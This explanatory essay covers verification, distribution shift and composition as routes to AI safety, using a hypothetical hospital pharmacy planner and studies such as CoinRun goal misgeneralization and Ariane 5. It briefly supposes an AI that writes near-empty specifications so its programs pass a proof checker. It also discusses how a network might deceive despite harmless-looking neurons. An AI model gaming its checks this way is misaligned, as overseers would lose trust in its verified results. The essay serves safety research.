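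Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would necessarily find such behaviour, and their tests suggest that some reward models are safe from it. They used two reward models to score 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 that a language model had written. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one of the reward models gave ambiguous results on the random text. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A model that used the best string 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average reward for a divergence of about 13, which is a very small gain for so much divergence. But these were small and medium-sized models from 2024 or earlier. Kwa and colleagues add that the reassuring theorems assume errors are independent of true value, which real errors probably aren't. The penalty can fail even without that assumption.

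The hospital's engineers could penalise the planner in the same way for departing from the pharmacists' past orders. Kwa and colleagues mention a simpler defence, which is to use a bounded score. The share of requests filled is already bounded because it can't exceed 100%, so no single error can outweigh everything else. The score can still be inaccurate, because a planner that fills every request with nearly expired doses scores the same as one that fills them all with fresh doses.

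### What a guarantee has to contain

Instead of perfecting the objective, the engineers could prove that the planner never does certain things, whichever plan scores best. Dalrymple and colleagues set out what such a guarantee needs. Their "guaranteed safe" AI system comes with a quantitative assurance made from three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
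- A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. It may give a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

In the pharmacy, the specification could require every ward to keep at least a day's supply of insulin. The world model would describe how fast wards use insulin and how long deliveries take. The verifier would have to show that the planner keeps stocks from falling below that minimum in every situation the model allows. The approach can in principle check the output of a system nobody understands, so the planner doesn't have to be constructed. But modular and interpretable parts are easier to verify, so construction would help.

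Unlike an objective, a safety specification must be something the system can satisfy completely. Once every ward has its day's supply of insulin, supplying more doesn't satisfy the specification any better, so the planner stops optimizing that measure. However, it still searches for the best-scoring plan among those the specification permits, and that plan may harm patients in a way the specification doesn't mention.

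Each part can introduce its own error. The world model, for example, may be wrong about deliveries. Dalrymple and colleagues would build uncertainty into the model, which weakens the guarantee. In their simple example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a decision every hour for a year and an ε of 1 in 10,000, that lower bound is 0.9999⁸⁷⁶⁰, or about 42%. The true probability could be much higher, though unproven, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm.

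People are especially difficult to model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a form of general AI. They suggest listing a range of things people might do and proving safety for all of them. For example, the engineers could assume that a ward will ask for between 0 and 40 doses in a day. A wide range makes the proof more trustworthy but harder to obtain, and it may force the planner to hold large reserves that another hospital needs.

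The specification can fail because "harm" is vague and any precise substitute is a proxy. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would give if they worked. A specification in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets ranks near the bottom, and one that encodes everything people might want in every context ranks at the top. Learning the specification from human behaviour is also difficult, because even unlimited data usually fits more than one set of preferences. A whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. For example, engineers can formally define a collision, but nobody can formally define correct recognition of a pedestrian in every image.

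A verified system can also fail because the verifier is faulty or because the physical machine violates an assumption of the proof. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending proofs to the hardware and adding sensors that erase the machine's secret keys when they detect tampering.

### Bugs around verified programs

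Programmers have been verifying software for decades, so there is some evidence about where the errors occur. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in and around three programs with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16. Each program keeps copies of the same data on several servers, so that the service survives if one of them crashes. The rules that keep the servers in agreement (the protocol) are notoriously hard to program correctly.

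| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the program to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | One check could never fail |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. One of the crashes happened in code that a tool had generated from a verified program. A server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind could make another server run out of a type of working memory, and the proof didn't cover memory use.

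The two specification bugs show that a proof can succeed without establishing what people think it does. If a network delivers the request "add one" twice, a server should add one only once. IronFleet did this correctly, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission. They had set out to prove linearizability, which they said did not include this behaviour as they understood it, so the two groups of experts had meant different things by the same term.

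In Chapar, a sample application uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". Anyone who can see the post should also be able to see the photo. The check was supposed to confirm that the photo was there, but it looked again for the post, which the program had just found, so it passed whether or not the photo was there.

Verification did eliminate the hardest faults, which are mistakes in the protocols. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for these and found none, whereas mature unverified systems contain many. They note that they studied only three research prototypes, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. They also built testing tools that automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs, which suggests that testing and proof work well together.

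A test of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, gave a similar result. Researchers used a tool, Csmith, to write millions of random programs in the language C, and compared the results from different compilers. By 2011 they had reported 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested had failed on some program. One was CompCert, most of which has a formal proof of correctness. An early version evaluated `-1 <= (1 && x)` as false, although the part in brackets is always 0 or 1 and the comparison is therefore always true. This bug and five like it were in a section that the proof did not cover.

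Two more CompCert bugs came from its world model. The formal description of one processor left out the limit on the size of a number in an instruction, so CompCert could produce instructions that the processor can't represent. Another program in the chain caught these instructions. Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stages, though it found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler it tested. In early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find a wrong translation, despite about six years of processor time spent trying.

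Omissions are still a problem in newer software. Raft, the protocol that Verdi also uses, has a formal specification, but Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes faults in programs based on it. Antithesis says such specifications are rarely complete, and that code is only as solid as the assumptions of the people or language models who write it. Antithesis sells software testing, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the findings from IronFleet and CompCert support it.

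### Letting AI write the specification

People wrote the specifications in these examples, but a constructed model as capable as today's best systems would need far more of them, and its builders would want help. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that AI check whether anything desirable is missing from what people specify. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them, and look for cases in which two candidates give different results. Such cases could help because people often find it easier to judge a case than to write a rule. For example, the engineers might be unsure whether a request is "filled" when a dose leaves the pharmacy or when it reaches the ward. An AI could find a day on which the two definitions favour different plans, and a pharmacist could say which plan is better.

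Letting AI translate ordinary language into formal language unsupervised is riskier, because a proof checker can establish that a formal statement is true, but not that it means the same as the original sentence. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a system that would translate much of the literature of mathematics and computer science and then prove the results. It would accept a translation if the formal statement had a proof and was useful for proving other statements, as the informal version was. This test is reasonable in mathematics, where a mistranslated theorem soon fails to fit with related theorems. It helps less with a hospital's rule about insulin, because nobody uses the rule to prove anything else.

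Goodhart's law also applies to proofs. Suppose developers reward an AI for every program that passes the proof checker, and also let it write the specifications. Passing is then a proxy for correctness, and the easiest way to pass is to specify very little. For example, even a bad planner satisfies the specification "returns a list of orders". The AI could do this without intending to deceive anyone, just as Chapar's programmers didn't intend to write a check that always passed.

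Developers can catch some incomplete specifications through negative testing, which means deliberately breaking the program to see whether it still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this by reversing conditions, blocking updates to stored data and deleting whole statements. If the pharmacy's engineers delete the code that rejects expired doses and the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't cover expiry dates. But this only works for things the program already does. If the code doesn't check expiry dates either, there is no check to delete, and someone has to notice the omission another way.

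### Is proof the only safe path?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is probably the only way to control AI systems much more capable than people. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that if a statement is true in every situation its assumptions allow, it has a proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. But no AI, however intelligent, can do something that is provably impossible.

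In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark calls the proof of the extracted addition program a toy example, but he thinks the method can go far enough to justify a ban on artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds. He compares this to the ban on selling drugs without such bounds.

The argument is sound for a property of the computer itself, because checking every state of a finite machine would, in principle, be a proof. But "no patient comes to harm" is a property of the hospital, so proving it requires an accurate mathematical description of the hospital. If that description is wrong, the AI could harm a patient despite the proof.

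*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a proof that any engineered object will behave well in the physical world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had used formal verification to show that the software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure.

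Dickson then asks what it would take to prove that a machine for making DNA can't produce anything harmful. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. A simulation also requires data on the starting state. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Even with a valid proof, people would have to inspect the actual machine to check that it matched the one in the proof. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker likewise says that the necessary biology is far beyond the state of the art. He or she supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

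One reader replied that Dickson had criticised a harder task than the one proposed. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a machine that provably can't make certain listed pathogens, and proving this doesn't require simulating the human body. The reply is correct, but the easier proof uses "not on the list" as a proxy for "harmless", which works well against known viruses but offers no protection against a new one.

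Other defenders of proof say that engineers don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. This is a good answer for software and some hardware, but a critic who supports proof-carrying code describes where it stops working. A program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors against each other, but a proof that it will never set off an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of ordinary requests would have to describe every way the rest of the internet could break.

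The proponents of constructability have similar doubts. They think formal proofs are often unreliable because the model of reality has to be extremely detailed and accurate. Their own plan includes trials in simulation, but a simulation is also a model of the world and can be wrong for the same reasons. They concede that the only way they know to rule out deep deception in a general superhuman system is to write formal proofs inside giant simulations.

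Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety plan relies on beliefs about the world that might be false, and that writing a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate picture of the world, so if such an AI is possible, a sufficiently accurate world model should be possible too. This second argument is less convincing, because a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose, while a dangerous AI needs to predict the effects of only one plan that works.

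The two sides are closer than the word "guarantee" suggests. Dickson thinks it would be much more reasonable to use formal models for rough estimates of failure rates, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept an upper limit on the probability of failure in place of a proof. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. Dickson replies that an estimate isn't enough when one failure could be a catastrophe, since few people would accept a DNA machine that makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time. An estimate is also much less useful when somebody is deliberately looking for a case where the system fails, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proof.

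The pharmacy's engineers can choose specifications that depend mostly on the software. They can prove that the planner never assigns one dose to two wards, never exceeds its budget, and never changes the allocation rule without the committee's authorisation. These proofs are useful because each rules out a class of mistakes, whichever plan scores best. The specification "No patient dies for lack of a drug" also depends on illnesses, lorries and nurses, so the engineers can only estimate how often it will fail. Even the guarantee about doses holds only while the planner's stock count matches what is on the shelf.

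## Why does an understood part fail on new inputs?

The hospital's engineers checked each module on a particular set of inputs, such as last year's prescriptions and deliveries. Once the assistant is running, doctors, suppliers and patients determine what it receives. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to build or check a system and those it receives in use. It can make a module fail even if its specification is right and its code has not changed.

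The prescription reader, for example, could fail in any of these ways:

- *It computes its function wrongly on inputs that nobody checked.* The reader records the number beside "dose" as the amount per day. One rare form gives the amount per week, so the reader records seven times the right dose.
- *It computes its function correctly, but the world has changed what its output means.* The reader correctly outputs "one vial", but the supplier has started sending vials that hold twice as much.
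- *Somebody picks an input to make it fail.* A person who wants a large amount of a drug finds out about the weekly form and uses it on purpose.

Understanding the reader helps most with the weekly form, because an engineer who sees the rule can ask whether every form gives a daily amount. Reading the code won't reveal the new vials, because the rule about vials is still correct and only the supplier's product has changed. When somebody picks the input, understanding helps both sides, since an attacker who can read the code can also look for its weak cases. A proof that covers every possible input holds no matter who picks the input. The proof for the extracted addition program covers all pairs of binary numbers, but nobody has a comparable description of everything a doctor might write on a form.

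### An error rate that depends on the hospital

Suppose the reader gets 0.1% of all forms wrong. The weekly form makes up 0.01% of forms, and the reader always gets it wrong. The hospital then takes over a clinic that uses this form for most of its patients, and the form's share rises to 20%.

| Per 10,000 forms | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly forms, all misread | 1 | 2,000 |
| Other forms | 9,999 | 8,000 |
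| Other forms misread | 9 | 7 |
| Total error rate | 0.1% | 20.1% |

The total is a weighted average:

total error rate = Σ (share of each form type × error rate on that type)

The reader's program determines only its error rate on each type of form, and the takeover doesn't change those rates. The doctors determine how common each type is, so a figure such as "99.9% accurate" depends on both the reader and one hospital's mix of forms.

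Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. A random sample of 1,000 old forms has about a 90% chance of containing no weekly form. The engineers would need nearly 30,000 forms for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and that form would be one of about 30 misread forms in the sample.

The part-by-part rebuild can fail this way because it assumes that new cases resemble the training cases. That assumption could hold perfectly at the old hospital, and a rebuilt reader could still misread a fifth of the forms after the takeover. The optional distillation step relies on the same assumption.

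One response to the rebuild proposal suggests a way to find such cases in advance. If developers search for a formula that describes a component, they may find several that fit the training data. They can then look for inputs for which the formulas give different answers. For example, "daily dose = the number on the form" and "daily dose = the number divided by the days it covers" give the same answer for every daily form, but differ by a factor of seven for a weekly one. The developers would then know that their data doesn't determine the answer for weekly forms. This works only if the search finds the second formula.

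### Explanations that fit only familiar inputs

Developers who copy a trained network need an explanation of it, which researchers usually find by studying the network on some set of inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether such explanations hold on other inputs. They trained small transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and scored them on predicting the closing brackets, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers simplified the numbers that control this search by keeping only the few directions in which the numbers varied most, a common step in interpreting a network. They then compared the simplified networks with the originals.

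The simplified networks with just four directions made nearly the same predictions as the originals on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the originals were still almost perfect, but the simplified versions often gave different answers. The researchers' analysis suggests that the simplification kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and lost details that the networks need on harder strings.

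Another simplification had the opposite effect. The network normally spreads its attention over several brackets, but Friedman and colleagues forced it to attend only to the highest-scoring one. This made little difference except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the simplified network did slightly better than the original.

Friedman and colleagues also tested networks trained to predict the next character in Java code. Simplifying one attention head, which seems to copy words from earlier in the text, had the largest effect. With that head simplified, the network agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in programming languages it had not seen. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text, and there was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java. The researchers studied only small models and simplified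 one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit might have larger effects.

An auditor who trusts the four-direction version will predict failures that the real network doesn't have. If a builder installs that version, the network will have those failures, but the builder will have an accurate description of the installed part. Tests on familiar inputs would not reveal these failures in either case. The single-bracket rule is more encouraging for builders because it shows that a cleaner part can handle new inputs better than the original.

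Bushnaq and colleagues say that when an explanation replaces a network's computations with simpler functions of another mathematical form, it is hard to predict how the network will perform on different inputs. This is one reason they decompose a network's actual weights instead.

### Two rules with the same score

Networks that behave identically on familiar inputs can still follow different rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Each training string satisfied both of the following rules or neither of them:

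- the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets;
- the brackets are properly nested, so no bracket closes before it opens.

The string ")(" satisfies only the first rule. All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but some accepted nearly all of 1,000 new strings like ")(" and others rejected most of them. A few single-layer networks accepted any new string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the ones a network should reject. Li and colleagues think the rule was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

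The researchers could often predict which rule a network would follow from its attention on familiar strings alone. Networks with an attention head that tracked where the nesting broke down usually followed the nesting rule. But these heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. Disabling the attention patterns made networks with one type of head worse at rejecting badly nested strings, but it made networks with the other type better at it, so those heads had been interfering with the rule. On the new strings, a quarter of the heads of this second type also attended to the opposite positions from those their earlier pattern implied.

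Disabling the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Disabling a component on familiar inputs therefore shows little about what it does on other inputs, which is a problem for developers who use this test to decide which components to copy.

Li and colleagues hope that interpretability will eventually provide something like engineering tolerances, which tell users where an instrument may fail. But they had hundreds of networks to compare and knew the possible rules in advance, which wouldn't be true of a large language model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes a related argument using a translation system. A component might respond to gender directly, or to profession as a substitute for gender. Researchers can reproduce the evidence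 for either reading, and can only tell which is right by testing each reading's predictions on new data.

A builder who writes the bracket checker as code has to choose between counting brackets and checking how they nest, and anyone who reads the code can see which rule the checker uses. But the builder can only choose deliberately if they realise that there are two rules. If the builder instead trains a module on people's labels for the same ambiguous strings, the module could learn either rule.

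### Short programs that still work on longer inputs

Some evidence suggests that networks that work on new inputs are also easier to turn into code. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers into a programming language whose operations match a transformer's own. The method first rewrites the whole network as a program, then removes the parts that have little effect on its output. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three, which count the characters and output the most frequent one.

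The researchers trained the networks on inputs shorter than 50 symbols and tested them on lengths from 51 to 150. They counted an extraction as successful if the program gave the same answer as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

| Type of task | Worked on longer inputs | Program extracted from these | Failed on longer inputs | Program extracted from these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
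| Recognising formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

All 17 successful extractions came from tasks on which the networks could handle longer inputs. One extracted program sorts numbers by repeatedly finding the smallest number larger than the current one, a method that works for lists of any length. This counts in favour of construction, because the skills that carry over to longer inputs are often ones people can write as a short program. A failed extraction is a weaker signal of whether a network can handle longer inputs, since the networks for five of the 11 tasks where extraction failed still could.

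The method replaces a step called layer normalisation with a simpler calculation, and this replacement tends to work only in networks that cope with longer inputs. That could explain part of the pattern, but when Huang and colleagues left the step intact in the other networks, they usually still couldn't shorten the program much. A larger limitation is that each network did a single artificial task. The researchers doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, although some of its skills might be.

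Inputs can also be new in ways other than length. The three-line program finds the most common character in a string of any length, but it would still count capital and small letters separately if its users decided that they should count as the same character.

### A capable agent with the wrong goal

The agent that learned to "go right" instead of "reach the coin" comes from an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels, where the only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin from its usual place at the right-hand end, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

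Misgeneralization is competent but unwanted behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. It differs from a wrong specification, because the reward in CoinRun correctly described what the designers wanted. It also differs from a loss of ability, such as getting stuck against an obstacle. Langosco and colleagues separate misgeneralization from loss of ability by comparing two probabilities of the agent's path τ. The first, p_agt(τ), is averaged over agents that pursue various goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is averaged over mechanisms that follow fixed rules without pursuing a goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low but p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ). They consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent that keeps its skills can use them to bring about a very bad outcome.

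A simple score can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed at random, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Understanding only one part of the agent could also have been misleading. One part chose the agent's moves, and another, used in training, estimated how good each situation was. The estimates were highest beside the end wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went straight through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. Someone who understood only the part that made the estimates might have expected the agent to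 stop there.

The researchers could prevent this failure fairly easily once they knew what to vary. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later replication, spreading coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But designers can't vary every feature of a game. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, so its training gave it no way to tell whether colour or shape mattered. When it later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

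Proponents of constructability discuss this failure and believe they can avoid it by refactoring the code (reorganising it to make it clearer without changing what it does), having a language model explain the rules of thumb in it, and simulating the agent's behaviour well. In readable code, "move right" and "move towards the coin" are different instructions, so a reviewer could spot the mistake before the agent played, which is an advantage over a trained network.

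But refactoring alone would preserve the mistake, since "move right" is simpler and passes the same tests. To catch it, the reviewer has to know that the coin might move, and the simulation has to move it. Early constructed systems would also contain small neural networks, and one of these could learn to detect "yellow" instead of "coin". The proponents' view is plausible for simple games, where reviewers can list most of what might change. Their flower prototype didn't test this view, because it was an image recogniser and pursued no goal.

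### A rocket part outside its range

Software written by people can fail in the same way as the prescription reader. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the cause to the unit that measured the rocket's position and movement. The unit's design, especially its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked.

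The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. The number stayed within that limit on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number became too large, the conversion failed and the unit shut down. The calculation was no longer needed at that point, because it served to align the unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4 it continued for about 40 seconds of flight so that the crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. The Ariane programme had used this feature once, in 1989. It had no purpose on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

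The engineers had understood the mechanism, having examined every operation that could cause such an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was wrong for the velocity-related variable on Ariane 5. The project partners had also agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

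The engineers ran many simulations of the complete flight, but from 1992 they planned to use a software model of the unit in place of the real one, which they considered fully tested on its own. According to the Board, including the real unit in the simulations could have exposed the error, as could a ground test that fed it simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight.

### Stating the range, checking it and falling back

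Builders who understand a part can protect it against new inputs by stating the range in which it works, checking that each input lies within that range, and providing a safe alternative when one doesn't.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board noted that the unit's specification didn't mention the operating limits its design imposed, and said that such a "declaration of limitation" should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. For the prescription reader, the declaration might be "forms that give a daily dose". Builders who know how a module works can derive many of these limits from its code, whereas users of an opaque network have to discover them by trial and error.

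A declaration covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include. An image module's range is also hard to state, since nobody can write down which photographs are similar enough to the training photographs. The new vials need a different kind of condition, "each vial contains 50 mg". This condition is about the supplier, and someone has to confirm it at every delivery.

It is easy to check whether a single number is in range, and the Ariane engineers did protect four variables this way. Checks on handwritten forms are less reliable. Suppose a check catches 95% of weekly forms but wrongly flags 1% of the others.

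| Per 10,000 forms | Before the takeover | After the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Forms flagged | 101 | 1,980 |
| Flagged forms that are weekly | 1 | 1,900 |
| Weekly forms missed | Almost none | 100 |
| Error rate on all forms, if staff correct every flagged form | 0.09% | 1.1% |

The check cuts the error rate after the takeover from 20.1% to 1.1%, and engineers can tell from the sudden rise in flags that the mix of forms has changed. But 1.1% is more than ten times the original error rate of 0.1%. Before the takeover, only about one flag in 100 is correct, so the staff may learn to ignore flags. The check also can't detect the new vials, because the forms look the same as before. Someone who wants to fool the reader can look for a weekly form that the check misses.

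When the check flags a form, the reader could stop and pass it to a pharmacist. Ariane 5 shows how such a fallback can fail. Its spare measuring unit had the same hardware and software as the main one and failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, which a spare unit protects against well, but it can't help when both units contain the same design error. Shutting down was also the wrong response, because the unit couldn't recalculate its position in flight. The Board recommended that sensors always keep sending their best estimate.

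That advice suits a rocket, which can't stop in mid-air. It would be dangerous for the prescription reader, because a guessed dose can be worse than a delayed one. The builders have to choose a safe response for each module, and understanding the module's code doesn't show them how much harm a wrong answer or a delay would do. A human fallback also has limited capacity. If the hospital receives 500 forms a day, the number passed to the pharmacists rises from about 5 to 99 after the takeover. If the pharmacists have time for only 40, the other 59 prescriptions will go unfilled each day, and the hospital will be under pressure to turn the check off.

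## What can go wrong when verified modules are joined?

The pharmacy's assistant can order far too much of a drug even if every input stays within its stated range and every module meets its specification.

Under its specification, the demand forecaster repeats last week's recorded demand. The planner orders 10% more than the forecast, as a safety margin. The engineers have proved that both modules do this. The forecaster's builders meant the field called "demand" to hold the number of doses the wards requested, but whoever connected the modules stored the planner's past orders there instead. If the wards request 100 doses every week, the two versions behave like this:

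| Week | Order if the field holds ward requests | Order if the field holds past orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 110 | 121 |
| 5 | 110 | 161 |
| 10 | 110 | 259 |
| 20 | 110 | 673 |

In week t, the faulty version orders 100 × 1.1ᵗ doses. Over the first ten weeks, the pharmacy buys about 1,753 doses, while the wards request 1,000. If the planner ordered 10% less than the forecast to reduce waste, the same mistake would shrink the weekly order to about 35 doses by week ten.

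An engineer who reads either module alone will find nothing wrong, because the fault is in the connection between them. To find it, the engineer has to follow a number out of the planner, through the record and back into the forecaster. That is easy with two modules, but 100 modules form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

### Small error rates that add up

Some modules, such as the prescription reader, have a low error rate instead of a proof. Suppose a system has 100 modules that are each right 99.9% of the time. If their errors are independent and the system needs all of them to be right, it is right with probability

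0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

or about 90.5% of the time. With 1,000 modules the figure falls to 37%. For a system of 100 modules to be right 99.9% of the time, each module could make only about one error in 100,000 cases.

Engineers can't calculate a system's reliability from its modules' error rates unless they also know how the errors are related. If a system needs all 100 of its modules and each is right 99.9% of the time, the system is right 99.9% of the time when the modules all fail on exactly the same cases, but only 90% of the time when no two ever fail on the same case. Shared errors therefore make a system more reliable when it needs every module, but less reliable when one module is a backup for another. Two independent units that each fail once in 1,000 uses fail together once in a million, while two with the same design error can fail together once in 1,000. Ariane 5 lost both of its measuring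 units because they shared a design error.

### Understandable parts, opaque wholes

One alignment researcher uses transistors to argue that people can understand every part of a system and how the parts are joined without understanding the whole. The researcher understands how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor, how to write a programming language for it, and how to train a neural network in that language, but still doesn't understand the trained network.

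The researcher applies the same reasoning to planning and self-protection. No transistor does either, but if a machine that does these things is possible at all, people can build it out of transistors. An organisation of well-meaning people can also do things that none of them wants, because no member sees the whole. The researcher allows an exception for members capable enough to predict the combined effect of their actions and coordinate. Supervising the parts closely doesn't solve the problem, because someone watching every logic gate in a computer as it ran a malicious program would see each gate working correctly.

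Some readers accepted this but thought it proved little. They argued that people can choose to join understandable parts into an understandable system, and that engineers regularly do so on an enormous scale. For them, the remaining difficulties were organising a large enough project and competing with equally powerful opaque systems that may be much easier to build. Others doubted that people understand existing large systems well enough to give solid guarantees about them.

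The transistor example is a weaker objection to construction than it first appears, because builders of a constructed model choose every part and connection, which nobody does for a trained network. The point about planning is harder to answer, since builders can make a dangerous planner entirely from readable parts. A system is also easier to reason about if its modules affect each other only through a few narrow interfaces than if everything affects everything else. Ordinary language is a poor interface in this respect, because people often fail to explain in words what they want, even to a seller who is willing to provide it.

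### Pieces that cannot conspire

In a personal account of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a researcher there warns that examining a network one neuron at a time can't rule out deception. Every neuron would pass, since a single neuron can't be deceptive, but the network could still be deceptive because of how its neurons interact. The researcher therefore wants to divide a model into pieces that are individually harmless and unable to coordinate, which in practice means pieces that are simple and independent of one another.

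ARC hopes to use such pieces to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe without assuming that its unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. The researcher illustrates the method by asking what share of whole numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Suppose 520 of 1,000 numbers checked do. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 52%. ARC's method starts from 50% and treats the numbers as unrelated, so the result changes the estimate only for the 1,000 numbers checked, and the overall estimate becomes about 50.000002%.

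The researcher admits that such an estimate could be terrible if the pieces were related after all. ARC is betting that some structure would then explain the relation, and that people could find and include it. Builders of a constructed system have an advantage because they can remove some routes for coordination, such as shared memory. But they can't remove all of them, because the forecaster and the planner have to exchange numbers to be useful.

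### Secrets that leak only from the combination

Computer security researchers have studied this problem for decades. In the late 1980s, Daryl McCullough showed that a system can leak secrets even if none of its parts leaks them when used alone.

In a simplified version of his example, two machines receive secret messages from outside and exchange a random number of secret messages with each other. Each machine publicly announces only whether it has handled an odd or even number of messages. One announcement alone reveals nothing about the outside messages, because the random messages could have made that machine's total odd or even. But every message between the machines counts in both totals, so comparing the two announcements cancels it out. If the machines receive three and two messages from outside and exchange seven, their totals are ten and nine. One announces "even" and the other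 "odd", so a listener can conclude that the combined number of outside messages is odd.

McCullough also described a stricter security property that does survive when systems are joined, so builders have reason to ask which properties carry over.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a similar result about what AI agents can do. Spera describes a system by its capabilities and by rules of the form "anyone with all of these capabilities also gains that one". The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything an agent can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The proof needs only one rule, in which u₁ and u₂ together give the forbidden capability f:

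cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

In the hospital, u₁ could be access to a list of the drugs delivered to each bed, and u₂ could be access to a list showing which patient is in each bed. With both lists, a module can work out which patients take drugs for HIV.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. To see how often AI agents combine capabilities, Spera examined 900 recorded runs from two public collections of tasks that require several tools. In 42.6% of the runs, at least one step needed more than one capability at once. Most such steps are harmless, like booking a flight, which needs both a destination and a date, so this figure doesn't measure danger. Spera works for a company and has filed a provisional patent on the verification method, and therefore has an interest in people taking the problem seriously.

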